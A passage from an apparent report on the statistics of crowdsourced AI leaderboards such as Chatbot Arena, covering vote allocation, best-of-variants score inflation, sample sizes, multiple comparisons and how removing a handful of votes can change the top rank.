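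To test the rule, LMSYS simulated votes from ratings it had fitted to 213,576 real votes. To estimate the pairs' win rates to a chosen precision, random sampling needed 6,800 votes and active sampling needed 4,400. To estimate the ratings, random sampling needed 17,200 votes, only 5% more than the 16,400 needed with active sampling. The gain is small because ratings also use indirect evidence, so they can be estimated without many votes on every pair. A team that only wants ratings can use a simple balanced schedule and lose very little precision.

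Votes on Chatbot Arena were spread very unevenly across pairs of models. By January 2024, there had been 3,053 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1, but only 30 between one version of Gemini Pro and Llama 2 13B. For the second pair, the fitted ratings are a better guide than the pair's own win rate, because the 95% interval for a win rate from 30 votes extends about 18 percentage points to either side.

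Chi and colleagues favoured fast pairs in Copilot Arena by estimating each pair's wait from past response times. They could move the rule closer to random choice when they wanted better coverage. The median wait fell from 1.61 seconds to 1.07, and every model still received between 2,000 and 5,000 votes. But a slow model makes any pair slow, so the rule mainly adds comparisons between two fast models. Slow models get wider intervals, and if cycles or task differences matter, their ratings also depend on a different set of opponents and moments.

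In *Fewer Battles, More Gain*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose pairs by their effect on the whole set of ratings. They use Fisher information, a standard measure of how much data reveals about the quantities in a model. For a Bradley–Terry fit, each pair contributes its number of votes times *p*(1 − *p*). They offer two possible goals. A-optimality minimises the average variance of the estimates, and D-optimality minimises the size of the joint region of uncertainty for all the ratings. Both goals favour the even schedule over the chain in the example with 200 votes. They report better efficiency and reliability than existing methods on simulated and real data.

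These designs all improve precision under the assumption that a single strength score is enough to describe each model. When that assumption holds, choosing mostly close pairs can save votes, but it also gives the organizer fewer chances to discover if the assumption is wrong.

### Unequal exposure on Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues made the best-known criticism of how Chatbot Arena treated different companies. They combined records of 2 million battles involving 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its competitors.

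*The Leaderboard Illusion* found large differences in how often Arena showed each company's models. Between January and March 2025, the most frequently shown model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of the sampled battles on its busiest day, compared with 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. The paper also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models without announcing it, while its public list of retired models had 47.

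Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve the experience for users. This is reasonable for a website that people visit to get good answers, but it measures some models more precisely than others. A model that appears ten times as often gets a confidence interval about a third as wide, although under the Bradley–Terry model the extra votes don't raise its rating.

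Arena also objected to a claim that open models accounted for only 8.8% of the leaderboard. Arena's own figure was 40.9%, because it included models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose training data and code are not fully public. A later version of the paper by Singh and colleagues reports the two groups separately, with 29.7% of the data going to open-weight models and 8.9% to fully open ones. The total of 38.6% is close to Arena's figure, so little of the disagreement remains.

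Exposure could still help a company in another way, because the company receives the requests sent to its models and could train on them. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena data. The models' win rates against Llama 3.1 8B on a test of 500 Arena requests were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, didn't improve.

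Arena pointed out that an AI model had judged this test and that the requests were a fixed set, so the gain may not carry over to votes by people. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the gain, but the experiment still suggests that companies can train for an arena's particular mix of requests, and that those with more of its data are better placed to do so.

### Publishing only the best of several variants

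The most serious charge was that companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the one they chose. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They identified the makers by asking the models who made them, an imperfect method. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that Meta then made one model public, which ranked second.

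The highest rating among several variants tends to be too high, even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose ten equally good variants each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points. Each rating has about a 93.3% chance of being less than 15 points too high, and the chance that all ten are is 0.933^10, or about 50%. So about half the time, the highest rating is at least 15 points too high, and its average excess is also about 15 points.

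For normally distributed errors, the average excess is the standard error times a factor that depends only on the number of variants. The factor is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. The next table applies this to equally strong variants that play opponents whose ratings are accurately known.

| Equal variants tested | Excess with 3,000 votes each | With 1,200 votes each | With 100 votes each |
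|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| 5 | 7 | 12 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 53 |
| 20 | 12 | 19 | 65 |
| 50 | 14 | 22 | 78 |

The number of votes affects the excess more than the number of variants does. Going from ten variants to fifty increases it by less than half, while cutting the votes from 1,200 to 100 more than triples it.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the two confidence intervals overlap and the difference is statistical noise. The copies were equally good, but a company that can submit two copies and publish the higher score still benefits from the noise.

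The two sides disagreed much more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in their text, but about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary of findings. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation, since more variants should give a larger gain. Arena's simulation gave a gain of about 11 points from 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

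Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains most of the gap. It argues that the larger figures mix luck with real differences between variants, and that they depend on how much spread the simulation assumed. A simple calculation supports this. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires their ratings to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 6 points, so nearly all of the spread would have to come from real differences between them.

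A better variant does deserve a higher rating, but the comparison between companies is unfair if some know they can try 27 variants and others submit one. Arena considers helping companies find their best model part of a benchmark's job, and says any company may test as many variants as its capacity allows, under a policy it published in March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories. They recommend that Arena publish every score and limit each company to a stated number of private variants, for example three at a time.

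Even the smaller estimate matters near the top of a leaderboard. In Arena's front-end list for November 2026, only 8 points separated third place from seventh, so an excess of 10 or 12 points could move a model past several competitors.

Arena also argues that the excess disappears as new votes arrive. It does, but slowly if the old votes still count. If a variant has an excess of 15 points after 1,200 votes, another 1,200 will only halve it. In response to the criticism, Arena said that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after release. A company that tests exactly ten wouldn't get the mark, although the best of ten equal variants with 2,000 votes each would be rated about 12 points too high.

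A cleaner solution is to choose the variant with one set of votes and rate it with another, so that luck in the first set doesn't affect the published rating. The same applies to a firm that tries ten settings of one model on its own engineers. If it collects 100 votes on each setting and reports the winner's rating from those same votes, that rating will be about 53 points too high on average, even if the settings make no difference.

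## How many votes it takes to tell two models apart

Even with a balanced schedule and a sensible mix of requests, chance affects the result. If two models are equally good, 100 votes will split 55–45 or more unevenly over a third of the time. The number of votes needed to rule out chance depends mainly on the gap between the models and rises steeply as that gap shrinks. The calculations below treat every vote as independent, which is the best case, since votes by the same person tend to resemble each other.

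### The sample-size formula

Suppose raters cast *n* decisive votes between A and B, and A's true chance of winning each one is ½ + δ, where δ is the preference margin. If the models are equal, A's share of the votes has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. A team that declares a difference whenever the share is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half will wrongly do so in 5% of studies of equal models, and this error rate is the significance level, α.

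The team also wants to detect a real difference. Its chance of doing so is the study's statistical power. For 90% power, A's share has to pass the limit in nine studies out of ten, so the true share must lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond it. The margin must therefore be (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√*n*, and solving for *n* gives

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

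β is the chance of missing the difference, and the two *z* values are 1.96 and 1.28. Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed.

| Rating gap | Better model's share | Votes for 90% power | Votes for 80% power | Chance of detection with 200 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 12,700 | 9,500 | 7% |
| 20 | 52.9% | 3,200 | 2,400 | 13% |
| 50 | 57.1% | 510 | 380 | 52% |
| 100 | 64.0% | 130 | 100 | 98% |
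| 200 | 76.0% | 39 | 29 | Over 99% |

These are decisive votes. About 74% of votes on WebDev Arena named a winner, so at that rate a team would need about 4,300 votes to get 3,200 decisive ones.

A study with 200 votes will almost certainly detect a gap of 100 Elo points but has only an even chance of detecting one of 50. A model needs about 57% of the votes for its lead to be statistically significant, which corresponds to a lead of 48 points. If the true gap is 20 points, every significant result will therefore overstate it by a factor of more than two. If the true gap is 10 points, about one significant result in eight will favour the worse model.

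### How often real models are this close

Lee (2026) examined how often real comparisons need hundreds or thousands of votes in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* Lee took public vote data, dropped the ties and calculated each pair's margin. A pair was a near-tie if the winner had at most 60% of the votes. Lee also repeatedly drew random samples of a pair's votes and counted how often a test found a difference, to see how detection depends on the number of votes.

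The data included Chatbot Arena, BigCodeArena, MT-Bench (a fixed set of chat prompts with human judgments), and Pick-a-Pic (where people choose between generated images).

| Data | Comparisons | Near-ties | Median margin of near-ties | Votes needed, according to Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34 | 6 (17.6%) | 0.072 | 506 |
| MT-Bench | 15 | 3 (20%) | 0.037 | 1,878 |
| BigCodeArena | 66 | 27 (41%) | 0.049 | 1,364 |
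| Pick-a-Pic | 5,016 | 710 (14.2%) | 0.045 | About 1,600 |

Most pairs were easy to tell apart. In half of the Chatbot Arena pairs, one model won at least 82% of the votes, and about 26 votes are enough to detect a difference that large. But buyers are usually deciding between closely matched models, so those pairs matter more to them than their share of the table suggests.

The Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench percentages are very uncertain. Six near-ties out of 34 are compatible with a true proportion of about 8% to 34%, and three out of 15 with 7% to 45%. The number of votes needed for the closest tenth of Chatbot Arena pairs is similarly uncertain. Lee's estimate is 395, but the interval around the underlying margin gives a range of about 76 to 810.

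Another problem with the BigCodeArena result is that Lee included every pair with at least 10 decisive votes, whereas the Chatbot Arena pairs had at least 200. With 10 votes, two equal models would fall outside the near-tie range about a third of the time, and a model that truly wins 65% of votes would fall inside it almost half the time. Two of the figures are also inconsistent. BigCodeArena had ten models, which make 45 pairs, not the 66 that twelve models would make. The formula gives about 1,100 votes for a margin of 0.049, not 1,364.

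The 41% may just mean that the models were similar, though Lee takes it as a sign that code remains hard to judge even when raters can run it. Zhuo and colleagues picked ten leading models of early 2025, and people would split their votes on such models even if every rater judged perfectly. Still, near-ties were clearly common in BigCodeArena, and its 4,731 votes average only about 72 for each of Lee's 66 pairs, including ties.

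### Whether a clever choice of prompts can save votes

Lee's main theoretical result is that concentrating on the prompts where two models differ most doesn't reduce the number of votes needed to tell them apart when the difference is spread evenly over all kinds of prompts.

Suppose there are several types of prompt, and type *i* gets $N_i$ votes and has margin $\delta_i$. Lee measures the evidence against the models being equal by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish two hypotheses. For small margins it is approximately

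$$K \approx 2\sum_i N_i\,\delta_i^2$$

Whatever test the team uses, its chances of a false alarm and of a miss add up to at least ½e^(−*K*), and only more evidence can lower that minimum.

A firm whose requests are half front-end and half back-end might have 200 votes to divide between them. If A wins 57% of votes on both kinds of request, the evidence is the same however the firm divides the votes. If A wins 64% on front-end requests and 50% on back-end ones, using all 200 votes on the front end gives twice as much evidence as an even split. But if the firm wrongly guesses that the difference is on the back end and uses all its votes there, it gets no evidence of a difference.

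Lee proves a general version of this. If a schedule gives one type of prompt less than its share of votes, the whole difference between the two models might lie in that type. So in the worst case, giving each type votes in proportion to how common it is works as well as any other schedule, up to a constant factor.

When the difference between two models is concentrated in a few types, testing every type briefly and then focusing on the ones with the largest margins can help. Lee tried this by replaying existing votes. In Chatbot Arena, it didn't raise average power and sometimes lowered it. In MT-Bench, it raised average power across the 15 pairs from 6.7% to 8.1%, an increase that would rarely change a study's conclusion.

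Because the theory squares the margins, a difference in either direction counts as evidence that the models differ. If A wins 60% on the front end and B wins 60% on the back end, *K* grows with every vote, although the two tie overall. Focusing on prompts with large margins may therefore show that two models differ without showing which is better for the firm's own mix of work.

Lee also argues that a carefully chosen set of prompts makes models easier to tell apart, because preferences then vary less from prompt to prompt. This is plausible, but Lee's evidence for it isn't strong. Lee measured about 1.5 times as much of this variation in Chatbot Arena as in MT-Bench. However, nearly every Chatbot Arena prompt had only one vote per pair, so the Chatbot Arena figure includes ordinary disagreement between voters, which Lee could separate out only for MT-Bench. The typical margins in Lee's main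 table are also slightly smaller for MT-Bench, although a comparison using 50 votes per pair favoured MT-Bench.

Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes, then putting the pilot's margin into the formula. In one worked example, a model wins 56% of 50 votes, so the team should plan for about 731 votes. Relying on that margin is risky because after 50 votes the true share could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. At 70% the study would need only 66 votes, and at 50% no number would be enough. A pilot can show that two models are very different, but it can't measure a small margin well enough to plan around. It is safer to use the formula with the smallest difference that would change the decision.

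### How arenas calculate intervals and rank ranges

Leaderboards usually report an interval for each rating, calculated with the bootstrap or a formula, rather than a test result for each pair of models.

If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, A leads by 70 Elo points. The bootstrap resamples these votes many times, and A might have 57 wins in one resample and 66 in another. The analyst calculates the lead in each resample, sorts the leads, and removes the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining leads run from about 0 to 140 points, which is the 95% interval.

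For BigCodeArena, Zhuo and colleagues ranked the models by their median rating across 100 resamples. Only two or three of those resamples fall beyond each end of the interval, so repeating the calculation could move the ends noticeably. Using 1,000 resamples takes little computation and makes the ends much steadier.

The formula instead looks at how quickly the likelihood falls on either side of its peak. If a slightly different lead would make the actual votes much less probable, the interval is narrow. For two models, the standard error of the rating gap is

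$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{174}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

If one model wins 60 of 100 votes, its estimated Elo lead is about 70 points, with a standard error of about 35 points and a 95% interval from about 0 to 140. With more than two models, the same method uses a matrix of all the pairings.

Neither method works well with very few votes. If A wins 9 of 10, the formula gives an interval from about 20 to 740 points. About a third of bootstrap resamples would contain no losses for A, and a plain fit to any of those gives A an infinite lead.

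Arena's leaderboards have also shown a range of possible ranks for each model. Near the top of LMArena's table for 9 January 2026, each model's range ran from one place below all the models whose entire intervals lay above its own to one place above all those whose entire intervals lay below. The third-placed model had a rating of 1479 ± 10. Only the leader's interval was entirely above that model's, and the intervals from fifth place down were entirely below it, so its range was second to fourth. The second-placed model had a slightly higher rating but could have been as low as fifth, because it had fewer than a third as many votes and so a wider interval. In LMArena's next available ratings, from 12 January, the two models were in the opposite order.

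In Arena's 12 February table, two models were both rated 1449. One had 1,643 votes and an interval of ±16, so it could have ranked from fourth to eleventh. The other had 16,009 votes and an interval of ±8, so it could have ranked from sixth to tenth. About ten times as many votes only halved the interval, probably because each rating also depends on the opponents' ratings, which are uncertain too.

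More votes can also change what the rating measures. Arena began counting votes from converted chats in May 2026 and noted that the extra votes would narrow the intervals. But those chats had longer and harder prompts, and more of them were about coding. A narrower interval doesn't help a buyer if the new mix of requests is less like the buyer's own.

### Which neighbours can be told apart

In the list that 凤凰网 printed for 16 to 22 November 2026, the top seven models had ratings from 1824 down to 1764. GPT 6.2 Sol (1754 ± 15), Qwen4 Max (1751 ± 16) and GPT 6.1 Sol (1743 ± 9) ranked eighth, ninth and tenth.

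Comparing two models requires an interval for the gap between their ratings. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the margin of error for the gap is √(a² + b²), where *a* and *b* are the reported margins for each model. For first and second place, this is √(16² + 11²), or about 19 points, far more than the 5-point gap. For second and third, it is 14 points, well below the 47-point gap.

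None of the other seven pairs of neighbours from third to tenth place can be told apart. Their gaps are between 1 and 10 points, and every margin is at least 12. (Ratings from a single fit are not quite independent, so these margins are approximate. An arena could publish exact ones, since it has all the votes.)

If the 5-point gap between the top two models were exactly right, detecting it with 90% power would take about 51,000 decisive votes between them. If they were mostly compared with other models, the gap would contain the errors of two separately measured ratings. Each model would then need about 100,000 decisive votes, even against well-measured opponents of similar strength. The leader had 2,042 votes in total, so it makes more sense to treat the two as tied and choose by price.

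### Why overlapping intervals can hide a difference

As a shortcut, many readers treat two models as tied if their intervals overlap. Codesota's *The Arena Ledger* (2026), a guide to these rankings, gives this as a rule: "Models with overlapping intervals are statistically tied".

Requiring two models' 95% intervals not to overlap is too strict a test of whether their ratings differ. If each rating has a margin of ±10 points, the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 20. But the margin for the gap is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, so a gap of 17 is significant at the 5% level even though the intervals overlap. If the intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at that level.

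The November list has several examples. The last column below allows for the number of pairs in a ten-model table.

| Ranks compared | Gap | Margin for the gap | Do the intervals overlap? | Significant on its own? | Significant among 45 pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 | ±19 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 and 3 | 47 | ±14 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 and 9 | 21 | ±18 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 and 10 | 26 | ±17 | No | Yes | No |
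| 7 and 10 | 21 | ±12 | No | Yes | Yes |

The models ranked 3rd and 9th are as far apart in rating as those ranked 7th and 10th, but the evidence for the second gap is much stronger because those two models had more votes. The gap between the models ranked 4th and 10th is larger than either, but it isn't statistically significant after the correction.

### Ten models make 45 pairs

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good models. Ten models form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, testing every pair would still find 2.25 significant differences on average.

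The chance of at least one false alarm is about 90% if the team tests each pair on its own direct votes. It is about 63% if the team uses fitted ratings from a balanced schedule, because tests that share a model tend to produce false alarms together. On a board with 90 models, like Arena's in June 2026, the average number of false alarms would be about 200.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 45 pairs, each test then uses a level of 0.11%, and a gap must exceed 3.26 standard errors instead of 1.96. In the November top ten, 23 of the 45 pairs differ significantly without the correction and 18 with it. Sixteen of those 18 pairs match one of the top two models against one of the other eight. The data therefore support a leading group of two but reveal little about how the other eight rank.

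The correction also roughly doubles the votes each comparison needs for the same 90% power, from about 510 to about 1,010 for a 50-point gap. A Bradley–Terry fit offsets much of this increase because it also uses votes against shared opponents to measure each gap. If *k* nearly equal models all meet equally often, comparing any two of them as precisely as a head-to-head test with *n* votes takes about (*k* − 1)*n* votes in total. For ten models and a 50-point gap, that is about 4,600 votes without the correction and 9,100 with it. Testing every pair on its direct votes alone would take about 45,000 with the correction.

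A team doesn't always need to correct for all 45 pairs. If it decided before the study to compare only its current model and one proposed replacement, it is making one test, even if the study included eight other models. If it wants to compare the current model with each of the other nine, it is making nine. But if it picks the most striking gap from the finished table, it has in effect tested all 45.

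Requiring two models' 95% intervals not to overlap is stricter than testing their difference at the 5% level, which partly offsets the failure to correct for the number of pairs. When the intervals are equally wide, the rule amounts to testing at about the 0.6% level, the Bonferroni level for nine tests. It is therefore too strict for one planned comparison and too lenient for a search through all 45 pairs.

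### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

Suppose model A wins 104 of 200 votes against model B. The result isn't significant, but it doesn't show that the models are equally good. A's true share could be between 45% and 59%, which means A could be anywhere from 34 Elo points worse than B to 63 points better. Lee makes the same point about inconclusive studies, and recommends reporting the smallest difference the study could reliably have detected. With 200 votes and 90% power, that difference is about 80 points.

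To support a claim that two models are practically equal, a team must first decide how large a difference it would ignore. If it would ignore gaps under 20 points, it can calculate a 90% interval for the gap and call the models equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −20 and +20. The interval is 90% because the method runs two tests at the 5% level, one against each limit. Even if the models are exactly equal, the team needs about 3,300 decisive votes for a 90% chance of showing equivalence, slightly more than it would need to detect a 20-point gap. With a limit of 50 points, it needs about 530.

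With 200 votes, the method can't establish equivalence within 20 points, because the interval is about 80 points wide even when the votes split evenly. The team can still choose the cheaper model, since it has no good evidence that the expensive one is better. But it should describe that as a decision about cost, and not tell its engineers that the two models write equally good code.

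## How few votes can change the top rank

A confidence interval shows how much a rating would vary across fresh random samples of votes, but not whether a lead depends on a small part of the votes already collected. Even a lead with a narrow interval can disappear when someone removes a deliberately chosen set of under 1% of the votes.

Suppose model A beats model B in 50,400 of 100,000 votes. A has a statistically significant lead of 2.8 ± 2.2 Elo points. But A is only 800 votes ahead, so deleting 801 of its wins, about 0.8% of the data, puts B on top. With a million votes split in the same proportion, the interval shrinks to ±0.7 points, but deleting A's wins still reverses the order once about 0.8% of all votes are gone.

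Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed a test in economics for whether removing a few observations changes a study's conclusion. In a study of small loans in Mexico, they found that one observation out of 16,500 determined whether the loans appeared to raise or lower household profits. Broderick and three colleagues later applied the test to AI rankings in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen et al., 2025).

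### Searching for the most damaging votes

Nobody can try every possible set of votes. There are more than 10^194 ways to remove 57 votes from 57,000. Huang and colleagues therefore use a shortcut:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes.
2. Choose two models and estimate how much removing each vote would change the gap between them.
3. Remove the votes whose loss would hurt the higher-rated model most.
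4. Fit the ratings again without those votes and see whether the order has changed.

The test for first place compares the leader with the other models, starting with the closest. Running it on a dataset of about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a laptop.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, use the same kind of estimate. Removing one vote changes the gap between models *i* and *j* by about

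$$\Delta(\theta_i-\theta_j) \approx -(y-p)\,(e_i-e_j)^\top H^{-1}x$$

Here *y* is 1 if the first model in the vote won and 0 if it lost, and *p* is its fitted chance of winning, so *y* − *p* measures how surprising the result was. The vector *x* is the vote's row in the regression, and $e_i - e_j$ is the row for a vote between models *i* and *j*, whose gap is being measured. The matrix *H* measures how much information all the votes contain about the models' strengths. The more votes a model has, the less any one of them moves its rating.

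If the test finds a flip in the top rank, the flip is certain, because the last step uses an exact fit that anyone can repeat. But the test can miss a small set of votes that would change the top rank. It adds up the votes' separate effects, and several votes can have a large effect together even when each seems unimportant alone.

In WebDev Arena, Oyarhoseini and colleagues' search removed 179 votes before first place changed, while Huang and colleagues needed to remove only 18. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried reversing votes instead of removing them. In their six other datasets, changing first place took 1.5 to 2 times as many removals as reversals. In WebDev Arena it took 15 times as many, which also suggests that their search missed a much smaller set of votes whose removal would have changed first place.

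### How many votes it took

Huang and colleagues tested seven sets of AI comparisons and two sets of sports results. The Chatbot Arena votes come from an older public release covering 64 models.

| Data | Who or what decided | Total | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
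| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Public | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | Public | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Public | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| Men's tennis | Match results | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

An earlier version of the study left out ties and found that removing 9 of 39,716 votes changed first place in Chatbot Arena, and removing 83 of 2,575 changed it in MT-bench. Some news coverage still uses the MT-bench figure from that version.

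Arenas often give models a shared rank when their intervals overlap, so Huang and colleagues also tested this kind of ranking, using bootstrap intervals. They found that removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place in Chatbot Arena. Such a change can be as small as one more model joining the group at the top.

A handful of votes can reorder two nearly tied models, but it usually takes far more to make the lower one look clearly better. Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a stricter standard for a clear reversal, under which the lower model had to overtake the higher one and their intervals could no longer overlap. In WebDev Arena, removing 3 votes swapped 12th and 13th place, but a clear reversal took 342 removals. Across their datasets, a clear reversal took about 13 times as many changes as a simple swap, on average.

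The 18 votes in WebDev Arena are harder to explain, because the leader's interval lay entirely above every other model's. Such a clear lead can depend on 18 votes only if one of the two models had few votes, probably no more than a few hundred.

### Two upsets in Chatbot Arena

The two votes that decided first place in Chatbot Arena were both about programming. One user asked how to make Python classes that others could install with the tool pip, and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13B, ranked 22nd, to the one from GPT-4-0125-preview. Another wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a student's CV and preferred StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th, to the same GPT-4 model. Without these two losses, GPT-4-0125-preview overtakes another version of GPT-4 and moves into first place. (Huang and colleagues say in one passage that it was already first, but removing a model's losses can only raise its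 rating.)

Upsets like these have the most influence because the fit gives a strong model a high probability of beating a weak one. A model should beat an opponent rated 400 points lower 91% of the time. A loss then differs from the expected result by 0.91 and a win by only 0.09, so removing the loss moves the model's rating ten times as far as removing a win, and nearly twice as far as removing a loss to an equally rated opponent.

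Removing one upset loss changes a rating only slightly. If a model has 1,000 votes and wins about 70% of them, removing an upset loss raises its rating by about 0.75 points. Removing two could therefore overcome a deficit of about 1.5 points, which is much smaller than the rating's 95% interval of about ±24 points.

Chatbot Arena's top two models had nearly equal ratings. Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the site's votes in each of 100 trials, and the leader changed in 23 of them. This implies that the gap between the two was about 0.07 standard errors, which is far from statistically significant. With a gap that small, a fresh sample of the same size would put the other model first almost half the time. The treatment of ties seems to have decided the order, because GPT-4-0125-preview was first in the earlier version of the study, which left ties out.

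The two votes look like mistakes. Vicuna's answer broke off before the end, and when Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, it rated GPT-4's clearly better in both cases. Broderick suggests in *Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (MIT News, 2026) that users may have misclicked or not been paying attention. Or the user may have preferred Vicuna's answer because it was much shorter. Since the test picks out surprising results, it will tend to find odd-looking votes even in good data, so these two examples don't show how common mistakes are.

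Removing two other losses to equally weak opponents would have had the same effect as removing these two, because a Bradley–Terry fit does not use the text of the answers.

### Whether experts made MT-bench more stable

MT-bench's human votes came from 58 expert raters, mostly graduate students, who judged answers to carefully written questions testing skills such as reasoning and mathematics. Huang and colleagues think these raters and questions are probably why its ranking was harder to change than Chatbot Arena's. The raters also called far fewer ties than Chatbot Arena's users did.

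But MT-bench also has only six models, which makes the percentages misleading. It has about 1,100 votes per model, compared with about 1,800 in Chatbot Arena, but far fewer votes in total because it has fewer models. If MT-bench had 64 models with 1,100 votes each, the 92 votes that changed first place would be 0.26% of the total, about the same share as in Search Arena.

MT-bench's leader, GPT-4, was also well ahead, winning 63% of its decisive votes against the runner-up, Claude v1. The gaps lower in the ranking were smaller, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed to remove only 13 votes to swap second and third place. The raters and questions were the same, so expert judgment didn't make every place equally hard to change.

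Huang and colleagues' data also suggest that the size of the gaps between models matters. When they excluded the runner-up from Chatbot Arena, changing first place required removing 38 votes instead of 2. When they excluded the models in second to fifth place, it required 63. The voters and the kinds of requests were the same, but the leader's closest remaining rival was further behind. MT-bench's AI-judged ranking and the tennis ranking, which had no raters, were also more stable than any of the rankings based on public votes.

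Expert raters may still help. If careful raters recognise the better answer more often, the better model wins a larger share of votes and its lead grows, so good raters may have produced some of the wide gaps. Testing this would require showing the same pairs of answers to experts and to the public. Until then, a team shouldn't expect expert raters to rank two nearly equal models securely.

Small studies can also look more secure than they are. In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that treats a conclusion as questionable if removing less than 1% of the data can overturn it. If raters prefer A in 104 of 200 votes, a team would have to remove 9 of A's wins to put B ahead. That is 4.5% of the data, so the result easily passes the 1% standard, even though a lead this small could well be due to chance.

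### Careless and planted votes

Real votes can also be wrong. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) studied what happens if some of an arena's users vote without caring about the answers. When such votes made up 10% of the data, two of the three models they examined moved by five places. The 10% was an assumption, because no study had measured how many users vote this way.

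Random votes shrink the gaps between models, just as habitual votes for the upper completion would in Copilot Arena. If 10% of votes are random, a 70-point lead falls to 63. This affects every model, so it shouldn't change the order much where the gaps are large. But in the middle of a leaderboard, where scores are close, a few points can move a model several places.

Careless votes are hard to remove because an operator usually can't tell a random click from an honest choice between two equally good answers. Zhao and colleagues also point out that open platforms give people free access to models but no particular reason to vote carefully.

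Dishonest votes are more dangerous because they all favour the same model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) cites work by Min and colleagues in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed Chatbot Arena's top ranks. In the paper's own simulation, changing the leaderboard took roughly a thousand votes.

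The researchers who ran that simulation worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on defences, including user logins and reCAPTCHA, a check that tells people from bots. They estimate that these defences make manipulation substantially more expensive. Arena's later filter for abnormal voting should also help, but a real person who votes a few times for their employer's model would still be hard to detect.

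### Whether votes disappear this way in practice

The removal test drops only votes that help one model or only votes that hurt it. One objection is that arenas don't lose votes this way, because a server fault or a spam filter would normally remove both wins and losses. When LMArena removed duplicate requests from WebDev Arena, it discarded 40% of the votes and the order of the models hardly changed.

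Huang and colleagues' random removals support the objection. In every dataset except Chatbot Arena's public votes, eight of the nine, removing 1% of the results at random never changed the leader in 100 trials. But this is a weak test, because a lead of only a quarter of a standard error would survive about 99% of such trials.

Broderick and colleagues reply that researchers can't assume missing data are random. People who refuse to answer a survey may differ from those who respond, and the people affected by a policy are never quite the people in the study. The abstract of an ICML (machine-learning conference) keynote on the arena study makes the same point about AI rankings. The tasks people submitted for voting aren't a random sample of later users' tasks.

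Arenas also lose votes in large groups when they retire models. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from each dataset, along with all its votes. In WebDev Arena, this removed 23% of the votes and moved five of the remaining models by up to two places. In Chatbot Arena, it removed only 6%, but 28 models moved, some by as many as ten.

The fact that two votes can flip the top rank doesn't predict what will happen to a leaderboard next month. When two models are already tied, it also adds little to what their intervals show. The test is more useful when a lead looks secure but depends on a small group of votes, as may have happened in WebDev Arena. Broderick and colleagues recommend keeping such results but being more cautious about applying them to somewhat different people or tasks.

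The test also gives the operator a list of influential votes to inspect. Deleting the ones that look like mistakes would be risky because most of them will be a strong model's losses. If the operator removes careless losses but keeps careless wins, that model's rating will be too high. It is safer to check all the votes by the same rule, without knowing which model won.

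## What changes when only a few experts vote

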